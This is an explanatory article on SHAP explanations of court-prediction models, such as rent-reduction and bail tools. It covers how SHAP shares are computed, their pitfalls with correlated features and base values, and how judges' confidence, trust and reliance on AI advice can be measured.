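# Do SHAP explanations make judges more or less confident in AI-predicted decisions?

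## SHAP explanations and predicted court decisions

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It compares that prediction with the model's average prediction and assigns each fact that went into the model a share of the difference. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* for models so complex that even experts struggle to interpret them. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) describe Shapley values, which SHAP computes, as the de facto standard for explaining models that work on tables of data.

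A judge might see a SHAP explanation when a shopkeeper who lost most of their income during a lockdown asks the court for a lower rent. The judge has the case file, a model's proposal to cut the rent by 40%, and a chart showing which facts pushed that figure up or down. Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues (2022) built a prototype of this kind for Italian judges, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies*. The chart could make the judge more or less confident in the 40% cut, or have no effect. Whether a change in confidence is warranted depends on whether 40% is a good answer.

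### Predicting a decision and predicting a person

Like the rent prototype, the model in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) predicts what a court will decide. For 102,721 US civil cases, it estimated at each filing how likely the plaintiff was to win, lose or settle. Overall, 61% of its forecasts were correct, but 95–97% were correct when it gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability. So even with one model, the confidence a prediction deserves varies a lot from case to case.

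Other models predict what a person will do. Risk assessment instruments used in American courts, such as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, rely on facts like age and criminal record to estimate whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

A correct prediction is easier to define for the defendant than for the rent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that a missed court date or a new offence gives a comparatively clear benchmark, while the right size of a damages award is intrinsically hard to measure. A rent reduction is much like a damages award. Researchers can compare the model's figure with what judges ordered, but judges may disagree with one another. The benchmark for defendants is also incomplete because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and many crimes go unreported.

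The two predictions also differ in how much of the judge's decision they cover. A proposed rent reduction is a draft ruling, so a judge who accepts it has decided the case. A risk score is one of several factors that a sentencing judge considers. The judge can believe the score completely and still depart from the accompanying recommendation for reasons of deterrence or retribution.

Models used in the same area of law can predict different things. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) models judges' own bail decisions, whereas most bail tools predict the defendant's behaviour. It identifies decisions that no reasonable algorithm could account for from the available court data. In one case, the judge's form recorded the defendant's claim that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, but the dataset did not include this claim. A SHAP chart can only divide a prediction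 among the model's *features*, the facts it takes as inputs, so it will have no bar for other relevant facts that the judge knows.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP is based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction, called the *base value*. The calculation starts at the base value, with no features known, then adds the features one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The change from adding a feature can depend on which features are already known, so the calculation averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

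As a formula, the share of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The term in square brackets is how much the expected prediction changes when feature *i* is added to that group. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly that group comes before *i*.

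For example, suppose there are two features, the tenant's loss of income and the lack of state support, and the average predicted rent reduction is 0.18, or 18%. The expected prediction is 0.30 when only the loss of income is known, 0.22 when only the lack of state support is known, and 0.40 when both are known. These numbers are invented, but the first and last are close to those in one of the charts by Parton and colleagues.

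| Order in which the facts are revealed | Loss of income adds | Lack of state support adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Support first | 0.40 − 0.22 = 0.18 | 0.22 − 0.18 = 0.04 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The shares are 0.15 and 0.07. They add up to 0.22, which is exactly 0.40 minus 0.18.

The order matters here because the two hardships add 0.12 and 0.04 on their own, or 0.16 in total, but 0.22 together. SHAP splits the extra 0.06 evenly, adding 0.03 to each. A judge who sees only the resulting 0.15 and 0.07 cannot tell that part of each share comes from the combination.

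Lundberg and Lee use "local accuracy" to mean that the features' shares add up exactly. They proved that only one way of giving each feature a single additive share satisfies local accuracy and two other conditions. First, a missing feature gets a share of zero. Second, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its share must not fall.

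The proof does not specify what it means for a feature to be unknown. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the unknown facts have to be filled in, either from past cases at random or only from past cases that match the known facts. Suppose that tenants who lost most of their income usually received state support, and that support lowers the predicted reduction. Using only matching cases would then give a lower figure for "only loss of income known" than using random ones. The features' shares can change with this choice even though the prediction stays at 0.40. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight such variants, all called Shapley values.

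The shares are also hard to compute, because each added feature doubles the number of groups in the formula. With twenty features, there are more than a million groups. Software therefore often estimates the shares by sampling, or uses shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

### What the judge would see

The simplest display of a SHAP explanation is a bar chart with one bar per feature. Each bar's length shows the size of the feature's contribution, and its direction shows whether the feature pushed the prediction up or down.

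A waterfall plot also shows the starting point, with the base value at the bottom. Each row moves the running total up (red) or down (blue) until it reaches the prediction. In the rent example, the plot would start at 0.18, rise by 0.07 and then by 0.15, and end at 0.40. By default, the software shows ten rows and groups the smallest features together. A force plot shows the same information along a single line, with the features pushing the prediction up or down from the base value.

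The units in a SHAP chart can mislead. According to the *waterfall plot* page of SHAP's documentation, the chart uses log-odds by default for one common type of classifier. A judge would need someone to explain that zero on this scale corresponds to a probability of 50%, and that a step of 0.15 is not 15 percentage points.

A SHAP explanation does not have to be a chart, so two studies of SHAP may have shown people rather different things. *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) presented the SHAP values for a defendant's risk score as two ordered lists, one of features that raised the risk and one of features that lowered it. The interface that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested showed the model's score with a bar chart and short verbal reasons derived from the SHAP values.

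### Counterfactual explanations and judges' reasons

A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For the shopkeeper, it might be that if the loss of income had been 40% instead of 80%, the model would have proposed a cut of 25%. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. A SHAP share is an average over orders, measured from the typical case, and it does not predict what happens when someone changes an input. For example, the share for lack of state support is 0.07, but the proposal would not necessarily have been 0.07 lower for a tenant who had received support. Even removing that one fact from the example lowers the expected prediction by 0.10, from 0.40 to 0.30.

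A judge's written reasons serve a different purpose from a SHAP explanation. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, distinguish explaining a decision, which means identifying the main factors that led to it, from justifying it, which means showing why it is right and just. SHAP only explains, and only the model's prediction. "Loss of income: +0.15" describes the model's calculation and does not show whether the law entitles the tenant to relief. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also stress that having to give reasons restrains decision-makers, because they must slow down and reach a result they can defend. A SHAP chart does not restrain the model this way, because it is computed after the prediction. The chart's form is also unfamiliar to lawyers. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) notes that judges and lawyers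 reason from precedent, and therefore proposes explaining predictions through earlier cases. Parton and colleagues accept that their own prototype does not supply a legal justification, and write that a judge who adopts the proposed figure must still justify it.

### Confidence, trust and reliance

Suppose the judge would have cut the rent by 20% on the file alone, but orders a 30% cut after seeing the model's prediction of 40%. *Confidence in the prediction* is how sure the judge is that 40% is right. *Decision confidence* is how sure the judge is of the 30%. *Trust* is the judge's attitude to the system as a whole, including its use in future cases. *Reliance* is how the judge used the prediction, in this case by moving halfway towards it.

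A judge's confidence in the prediction can differ from their confidence in their own decision. A judge who finds the chart absurd and rejects the proposal may have very low confidence in the prediction but very high confidence in their decision. If a study reports that explanations "increased confidence", it therefore matters which of the two it measured.

Attitudes also don't reliably predict behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that researchers who measure trust only by questionnaire could wrongly conclude that people will, or will not, rely on a system. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) In survey experiments by Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, legal and law enforcement professionals expressed scepticism about algorithms but were willing to use them. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers measure trust, distinguishes an explanation's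 effect on trust in one interaction from its effect on someone's general attitude to AI.

Several other terms depend on whether the model was right. *Overreliance* is following a wrong prediction, and *underreliance* is overriding a right one. *Overtrust* is more confidence or trust than the system's accuracy justifies. *Automation bias* is a tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. A rise in confidence alone is not evidence of any of these, and it may be an improvement if the judge was too sceptical of a good model to begin with.

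### Reassurance or exposure

There are two opposed expectations about what a SHAP chart will do to a judge's confidence.

One possibility is that a SHAP explanation reassures the judge. Lundberg and Lee open their paper with the hope that correctly interpreting a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust". A judge who sees that loss of income and lack of state support drove the proposal might recognise these as things a court should care about and feel safer with the 40%. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also expect explanations to reassure, but they regard this as a danger. They think machine explanations serve only one of the purposes of legal reasons well, which is to add to the authority of the person or system that made the decision. In their view, an explanation could make a prediction more acceptable without improving it.

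The other expectation is that the chart exposes the model's faults. Explanation methods were developed partly to help engineers debug models, and court prediction models have many faults to find. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria et al., 2026) examines models that predict UK Employment Tribunal outcomes from texts written after the decision. Some features of those texts leak the result, and a model trained on only the 4% of features identified as leakage still outperformed human experts. Its accuracy would impress a judge, but a SHAP chart might reveal the leak by giving the largest shares to phrases from the judgment that disclose the outcome. The judge would still have to recognise this as a fault. In the waterfall example in SHAP's documentation, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted chance that a person earns over $50,000 a year.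 That looks wrong, but according to the documentation, explaining it would require a closer look at the data, which a judge could not take during a hearing.

SHAP explanations could make the same judge more confident in some cases and less confident in others. Ideally, they would raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones, and an average across cases could then show no change.

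Direct evidence from judges is scarce. In a small survey for the Italian rent project, judges reported their confidence before and after seeing a SHAP explanation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal courts, published mainly between 2010 and 2025, and found "substantial gaps" in what is known about how judges respond to AI advice, explained or not. Most of the relevant evidence comes from other professionals and laypeople who saw SHAP explanations, judges who saw another type of explanation, and courts where judges received a risk score without a SHAP explanation.

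## What a SHAP explanation says about whether a prediction is right

Suppose a clerk enters the shopkeeper's loss of income as 80% instead of the 8% recorded in the file, and the model's output is therefore a 40% rent cut. The SHAP chart will look the same as the chart for a tenant who really lost 80%. A careful judge might notice the 80% printed beside the bar, but the mistake can't be detected from the SHAP calculation.

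The shares add up exactly whether the prediction is right or wrong. The sum doesn't include what a court ordered or should have ordered. If the right reduction was 20%, the model is off by 20 points, but the chart doesn't show that error.

### When a plausible chart should raise confidence

A judge can still learn something from the chart's content, such as whether the longest bars belong to facts that matter in law. How much confidence this justifies depends on how often sensible-looking charts accompany right predictions and how often they accompany wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer:

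$$P(R\mid C)=\frac{P(C\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(C\mid R)\,P(R)+P(C\mid \text{not }R)\,P(\text{not }R)}$$

Here *R* means that the prediction is right, and *C* means that the chart looks plausible to the judge. A predicted rent cut, for example, might count as right if it is within five points of what the court would order after a full hearing.

Suppose a judge knows that the model is right in 80% of cases. Of 1,000 predictions, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. If the SHAP chart looks plausible for 90% of the right predictions and 85% of the wrong ones, the judge will see 720 plausible charts with right predictions and 170 with wrong ones. A plausible chart should then raise the judge's confidence from 80% to 720/890, or about 81%. If the chart looks plausible for only 30% of the wrong predictions, the judge will see 60 plausible charts with wrong predictions instead of 170, and a plausible chart should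 raise confidence to 720/780, or about 92%.

| How often charts look plausible | Confidence after a plausible chart | Confidence after an implausible chart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of right predictions, 85% of wrong ones | 81% | 73% |
| 90% of right predictions, 30% of wrong ones | 92% | 36% |

These rates are hypothetical. If the two rates were equal, the chart should not move the judge at all, however sensible it looked.

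The same arithmetic limits how far average confidence should rise. With rates of 90% and 30%, the judge ends up 92% confident in 780 cases and 36% confident in 220. The average is 80%, the same as the judge's initial confidence. So if a judge's initial confidence matches the model's accuracy, seeing charts for a representative mix of cases should leave average confidence unchanged. A rise in the average could be justified if the judge started out too sceptical, or if the sample contained unusually many right predictions.

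*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) similarly argues that trust in a model's correctness requires the user to have access to the patterns that distinguish its correct cases from its incorrect ones. Even a model that does no better than chance overall can earn more trust on particular cases if an explanation shows which types of case it tends to get right.

A chart may also add little to what a judge already has. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation cannot improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who already has the facts of the case and the model's prediction. The software computes the explanation from the model's inputs and prediction, so the explanation contains no further information about the case. But the ideal decision-maker in this proof also knows exactly how facts and predictions relate to the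 truth, and no judge does. A chart might therefore help a judge notice something they had overlooked in the file.

Some explanations help to separate right predictions from wrong ones. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) tested a method that finds a set of pixels sufficient to guarantee an image model's output. The size of this set was about as good a guide to errors as the model's confidence score, in tests on 500 right and 500 wrong classifications each for handwritten digits and traffic signs. However, this result concerns images and a method other than SHAP. Since the confidence score worked about as well, the result also suggests that courts could simply show the judge the model's probability. In the US civil cases described earlier, that probability was a good guide to which forecasts were right.

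### Facts that overlap

Judges can only use a chart's content as evidence if they read it correctly, and correlated features make this hard. Suppose the rent model also receives the shop's fall in turnover, and in every past case this figure matches the loss of income exactly. The new feature tells the model nothing, and the proposal stays at 40%. But if the software fills in unknown facts from matching past cases, the chart changes:

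| Feature | Share without turnover | Share with turnover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of income | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Fall in turnover | (not in the model) | 0.07 |
| Lack of state support | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Loss of income now adds something only in the orders where it comes before turnover, because turnover already provides the same information. Its share falls by more than half. The share for lack of state support rises, because it adds 0.10 whenever either of the two matching facts is already known, which now happens in four of the six possible orders instead of one of two. A judge who saw the chart without turnover would say that lost income mainly drove the proposal, while a judge who saw the chart with turnover would rank lack of state support first.

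Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive this effect in general and show that it can distort fairness audits. If a sensitive feature has a perfect stand-in, two audits of effectively the same model can produce different numbers, depending on whether the stand-in counts as a separate feature. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, describe a more realistic case, in which several features depend causally on a protected attribute and lower its ranking. For example, a risk score might use a defendant's ethnicity, neighbourhood, school and number of police stops. If these overlap, SHAP splits the credit among them, and ethnicity might end up among the small features that the software groups together in the last row, where the judge would not see it.

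### An average that matches no case

Every SHAP share is part of a comparison with the base value, which can be an odd point of comparison. Suppose courts refused any reduction to 64 of every 100 past tenants and halved the rent for the other 36. The average cut is 18%, but no tenant received that amount. A model trained on those cases would have a base value near 18%, and its chart would account for the gap between 18% and the predicted 40%. The judge probably wants to know why the tenant should get 40% instead of nothing, or instead of the 25% that the landlord has offered. Kumar and colleagues argue that the base value, though called an expected value, may not be "expected" by anyone who understands the situation. Wan and colleagues add that a decision-maker has no obvious way to compare it with their own expectation.

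A SHAP chart depends on which group the software compares the case with. If the software compared this shopkeeper only with tenants who had lost just as much income, the base value in the rent example would be 30%. Loss of income would get a share of zero, since everyone in the group had the same loss, and lack of state support would get all 10 points. The prediction would still be 40%. *The Explanation Game* (2019) traces differences between existing methods to their choice of comparison group. A judge who does not know which group the software used cannot tell whether a short bar means that the fact is unimportant or just common in that group.

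### Filling in unknown facts

Whether a feature gets a bar at all can depend on whether unknown facts are filled in from random or matching past cases. Suppose a risk model has ethnicity among its inputs but ignores it and relies on neighbourhood, which is closely correlated with ethnicity. With random cases, ethnicity gets no bar because the model doesn't use it. With matching cases, learning the defendant's ethnicity changes the likely neighbourhood and therefore the expected score, so ethnicity gets a bar.

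Researchers disagree about whether a SHAP chart should show a bar for a feature that the model ignores. Kumar and colleagues report that some welcome the bar because it can expose a proxy for a protected trait, while others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Either choice could mislead a judge, who might take a bar for ethnicity to mean that the model uses the defendant's ethnicity directly, or a missing bar to mean that the score has nothing to do with ethnicity.

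Filling in facts at random also produces impossible people. The software might combine a defendant's age of 19 with someone else's 25-year criminal record. The training data contained no such person, so the model's output for them is close to arbitrary, but the software still includes it in the average used for the real defendant's chart. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that matching cases preserve the links between facts but are hard to find when there are many features.

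### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Wan and colleagues describe a misreading that would remain even if the technical choices were settled. In their example, where a model predicts the risk of long-term unemployment, a SHAP explanation has the form "because the person is over 56, the predicted risk is high". This means that the feature "56+" raised the model's output, but readers easily take it to mean that being over 56 causes long-term unemployment. Wan and colleagues argue that people understand the world through a few strong causes, so an explanation phrased in causal terms fits easily with what they already believe.

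In court, mistaking an accurate explanation of the model for evidence that its prediction is right could lead to errors of law as well as fact. Suppose tenants without a lawyer won smaller reductions in the past, and the chart contains the row "no lawyer: −0.05". The row may describe the model perfectly, but those smaller reductions may be an injustice that the judge ought to correct.

Two models that make the same predictions from the same data often get different SHAP charts, though the charts should be similar if they reported causes in the world. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared pairs of models 93,510 times across 24 datasets, in cases where the models' predictions agreed. In 35.4% of comparisons, the correlation between the two SHAP rankings was below 0.5. The rankings disagreed much more often between different types of model, such as decision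 trees and linear models, than within one type. A linear model cannot represent combinations of facts, so it divides the credit differently. Thackshanaramana gives the example of a defendant whom two models both rate as high risk, where one chart puts prior convictions first and the other puts age first. A judge may well find prior convictions the more respectable reason and trust that prediction more, even though the two predictions are the same and so are either both right or both wrong.

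Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, tested the same misreading on medical data. They altered a diabetes dataset so that age no longer correlated with the disease, then trained a model on it. SHAP still gave age some importance. That may fairly describe how the model responds to changes in age, but a reader would be wrong to take it as a finding about diabetes.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

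An explanation's *faithfulness* is easy to confuse with its *plausibility*. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing "regardless of whether the model was correct or whether the interpretation is faithful". A judge looking at a chart can assess only its plausibility, because assessing faithfulness requires tests on the model. Even a perfectly faithful chart may describe a bad model.

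Kumar and colleagues report that managers in one company's data science team immediately judged a model useful because some highly weighted features matched their business intuitions. When other features looked wrong, a data scientist reminded them that models do not approach data as humans do, so the mismatches did not count against the model. Under Bayes' rule, evidence should raise confidence only if a different result would have lowered it, so seeing the feature weights should not have made these managers more confident.

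Recent work on legal text models shows that an explanation can be faithful to the model without giving sound legal grounds for its prediction. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They then used two methods, neither of them SHAP, to extract the passages behind its predictions. One method did well on tests of faithfulness. Its passages scored 0.61 for *sufficiency*, compared with 0.25 for random passages, meaning that the model largely kept its prediction when it saw only those passages. But a legal expert who read the passages for ten cases found that in seven they neither supported a violation nor sufficed to establish one. The expert found the same in nine of ten cases for the other method. Many passages were fragments such as "stated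 that, based".

This result comes from one expert and ten cases, and a chart with named facts would be far more readable than those fragments. SHAP came closer to lawyers' views when Rawal and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts appeal outcomes in India. They measured how well SHAP's scores picked out the parts of a judgment that human annotators had marked as important. SHAP scored 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and random scores got 0.47. Rawal and colleagues caution that agreement with law students does not necessarily make an explanation better.

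The faithfulness of SHAP explanations can also change when the quality of the predictions doesn't. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) retrained a model of human rights cases to try to make it fairer. They then masked all but the 5% of words that SHAP ranked highest and measured how much the prediction changed. The average change was 0.13 for the original model and 0.17 for the retrained one, so SHAP's top words had become a less faithful summary. Neither predictive performance nor the disparities between groups reliably changed.

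Shanklin and colleagues show that standard measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a case file mentions the lost income twice and an explanation highlights only one mention. That mention alone may be enough to preserve the prediction, so one measure would count the explanation as faithful. Another would count it as unfaithful, because deleting the highlighted mention doesn't change the prediction while the other mention remains.

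A more direct check is to change a decisive fact and see whether the output changes as it should. *JPO* (2026) describes a model that predicts criminal sentences and writes out its reasoning. In early experiments, the system that wrote the training examples was given the correct judgment and produced explanations by working backwards from it. Legal collaborators later ran the check on 500 test cases, editing one decisive fact in each, such as the grade of injury or the quantity of drugs. A court could commission the same test for a model with SHAP charts.

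### The chart as an error detector

Defenders of SHAP can accept these limits and still argue that the chart is useful mainly for lowering confidence when something is wrong. For example, the judge may know that the landlord already waived three months' rent but find no bar for it. The longest bar may be for the registry where the tenant filed the case, or the tenant's nationality may be lowering the figure. With the 90% and 30% rates above, an implausible chart should cut the judge's confidence from 80% to 36%, while a plausible one should raise it only to 92%.

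Some evidence suggests that SHAP can expose errors like these. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied it to a model that detects toxic comments. When the model wrongly flagged a comment, SHAP sometimes showed that single words had driven the prediction, such as swearing or political jargon that was harmless in context. A court model might react the same way to the word "fraud" in a sentence saying that nobody alleged fraud. El Kacemi and colleagues cite research on hate speech in which explanations could flag biased predictions but were unreliable for choosing the fairer model.

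Spotting an error this way takes knowledge that the chart does not supply. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) argues formally that explanations cannot improve people's understanding of a model's errors without some assumptions about human intuition. Judges are probably well placed in the rent case, since they know which facts the law makes relevant. Their intuitions about what predicts reoffending may not be as good.

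The three kinds of warning are not equally dependable. The judge needs only a list of the model's inputs, not SHAP values, to learn that it ignores the waived rent. A forbidden factor is a good reason to refuse to use a prediction, but the prediction may still be accurate, so confidence in it need not fall as far as reliance on it. A short bar does not show that a suspect factor had little influence. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a feature that matters to a prediction can get a Shapley value of exactly zero, while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value. This can happen, for example, when opposite effects cancel out. Suppose a history of late payments raises the expected rent cut by 4 points when nothing else is known, but lowers it by 4 points once the loss of income is known. The average is zero, yet the late payments make the tenant's proposed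 cut 4 points smaller. Developers can also deliberately make a model's explanations misleading.

The evidence on whether explanations help people catch errors is mixed. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) found that participants expected an AI to be mostly correct and got more help from explanations when it was wrong, as the defenders would hope. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies. Some participants used their knowledge of the features to find evidence against a prediction, but overall, explanations that scored each feature increased overreliance and did not improve decisions. Showing two similar past cases, with the model's predictions and the true answers, worked better. Guo and colleagues found something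 similar in a theoretical analysis of chest X-rays, where similar cases on their own carried more information about whether a patient was ill than SHAP values did.

Part of the difficulty may be reading the charts. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), participants tried to detect a misclassification from explanations, and those with SHAP charts struggled to tell when a feature's value raised the predicted probability. Kumar and colleagues cite another experiment, which found no evidence that SHAP helped users assess whether predictions were correct.

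*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) comes closest to the Bayesian test, although it used explanations in ordinary language instead of SHAP. Adding these explanations improved participants' overall use of the advice by 2 to 4 percentage points. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

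## How confidence, reliance and overtrust are measured

Researchers can ask judges how confident they feel about a prediction, or record what the judges do with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice and found little consensus on what to measure. Sixteen of the experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen reported overreliance, and eight reported underreliance. In eight experiments, researchers asked participants how confident they were. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, mostly laypeople and crowd workers.

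### Confidence ratings

The simplest measure of confidence is a single question. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked participants "How confident do you feel in your decision?" on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after they saw the AI's advice. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues offered fraud analysts three answers: weak, moderate or strong. Both questions measure people's confidence in their own decision, not in the AI's prediction.

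A single confidence rating takes a busy judge only a few seconds, but it is noisy, and people use scales differently. Researchers also can't detect overtrust from a 1-to-7 rating, because "6 out of 7" does not correspond to any level of accuracy. If judges state a probability instead, researchers can compare it with how often the model is right. Judges who are on average 90% confident in predictions that are right 80% of the time are overconfident by 10 percentage points.

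A judge who reports 80% confidence in every case matches this model's accuracy on average but cannot tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore need to compare judges' confidence in right predictions with their confidence in wrong ones, which applies the earlier Bayesian test to real people. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) likewise distinguish calibrating trust case by case from increasing it, and point out that increasing trust in an inferior model deceives people.

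### Trust questionnaires

A questionnaire averages the answers to several statements to reduce random error. Schemmer and colleagues used four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI". The answers were highly consistent with one another, but that does not show that people's trust matched the quality of the system. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found that the type of explanation affected trust scores, but found no significant effect of the noise level in its experiment. So a trust score may depend more on how a system presents its output than on how good the output is.

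Participants also usually answer the questionnaire once, at the end, so it can't show whether SHAP charts raised their trust in some predictions and lowered it in others.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. All four of Schemmer and colleagues' statements favour the AI, so someone who agreed strongly with everything would get the maximum trust score of 7. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) used twelve statements, of which the first five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". If researchers reverse the scores on those five, the same person would get 4.5. Mixed wording limits this bias, though starting with statements about deception and harm might make people more suspicious.

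### Agreement and switching

The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the AI's prediction. It can be high even if the prediction had no influence, because the person may have reached the same answer alone. The *switch rate* avoids this problem by including only cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI. It is the share of those cases in which the person changed to the AI's answer.

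In the online experiment reported in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people judged whether university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Participants agreed with 73% of its predictions. But those who had to decide before seeing the prediction changed their minds in only 35% of the cases where their first answer differed from it.

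Neither rate depends on whether the advice was right. Measuring the accuracy of final decisions helps, but it can mislead when the AI is much more accurate than the people. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so following the AI more often would tend to raise people's accuracy. The explanations and other displays did raise accuracy, but they increased acceptance of wrong predictions as well as right ones.

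### Weight of advice

A rent reduction is an amount, so a judge can move part of the way towards the model's figure. The usual measure of this movement is the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final}-\text{initial}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial}}$$

A judge who moves from a 20% to a 30% reduction after receiving advice of 40% gives the advice a weight of (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) relates the weight to a simple model in which people average two estimates, weighting each by how precise they think it is. In that model, a weight of 0.5 means the judge considers the AI's figure as precise as their own, and 0.8 means four times as precise.

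The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the judge's first estimate. Suppose the model predicts 40% and the judge starts at 38%. A small change to 42% gives a weight of 2, and a small change to 37% gives −0.5. If the judge starts at 40%, the formula divides by zero. Researchers who drop such cases exclude the ones where judge and model agreed most closely, and where a chart might still have raised the judge's confidence.

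An average weight can also fail to match any individual judge. If five judges adopt the figure and five ignore it, the average is 0.5. The weight also doesn't measure whether a judge was right to move. If the correct reduction was 30%, the judge in the example moved to the correct figure, but if it was 20%, the advice created a 10-point error.

### Right advice and wrong advice

To measure overreliance and underreliance, researchers need to know which predictions were right. In an invented example, a judge decides 100 yes-or-no cases using a model's predictions without explanations, and the model is right in 80 of them. The judge then decides 100 similar cases using the same model with explanations.

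| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right predictions followed, out of 80 | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong predictions followed, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Agreement rate | 68% | 84% |
| Overreliance | 40% | 80% |
| Underreliance | 25% | 15% |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 | 72 |

With explanations, the judge avoided eight errors by following more right predictions but made eight new ones by following more wrong predictions. A researcher would therefore report increased reliance after measuring only agreement, but no effect after measuring only accuracy. The two sets of errors may not be equally serious, for example if one consists of mistaken detentions and the other of mistaken releases. Following the model every time would have given 80 correct decisions, more than the judge made in either condition.

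Schemmer and colleagues argue that figures like these still mix up influence and coincidence. They therefore have people decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, and count only cases in which the first decision and the advice differ. This gives two measures of appropriate reliance:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which people switched to the right answer, out of those in which they were first wrong and the advice was right.
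- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which people kept the right answer, out of those in which they were first right and the advice was wrong.

Suppose that, before seeing any prediction, the judge in the example correctly answers 56 of the 80 cases the model gets right and 14 of the 20 it gets wrong. Suppose also that the judge never changes an answer that matches the model's.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
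| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative AI reliance | 4 of 24 (17%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 12 of 14 (86%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |

Without explanations, the judge followed eight wrong predictions but had already made the same mistake in six of those cases, so the model misled the judge only twice. With explanations, it misled the judge ten times, a fivefold increase. The ordinary overreliance rate only doubled, from 40% to 80%, because it also counts cases where the judge had already made the same mistake.

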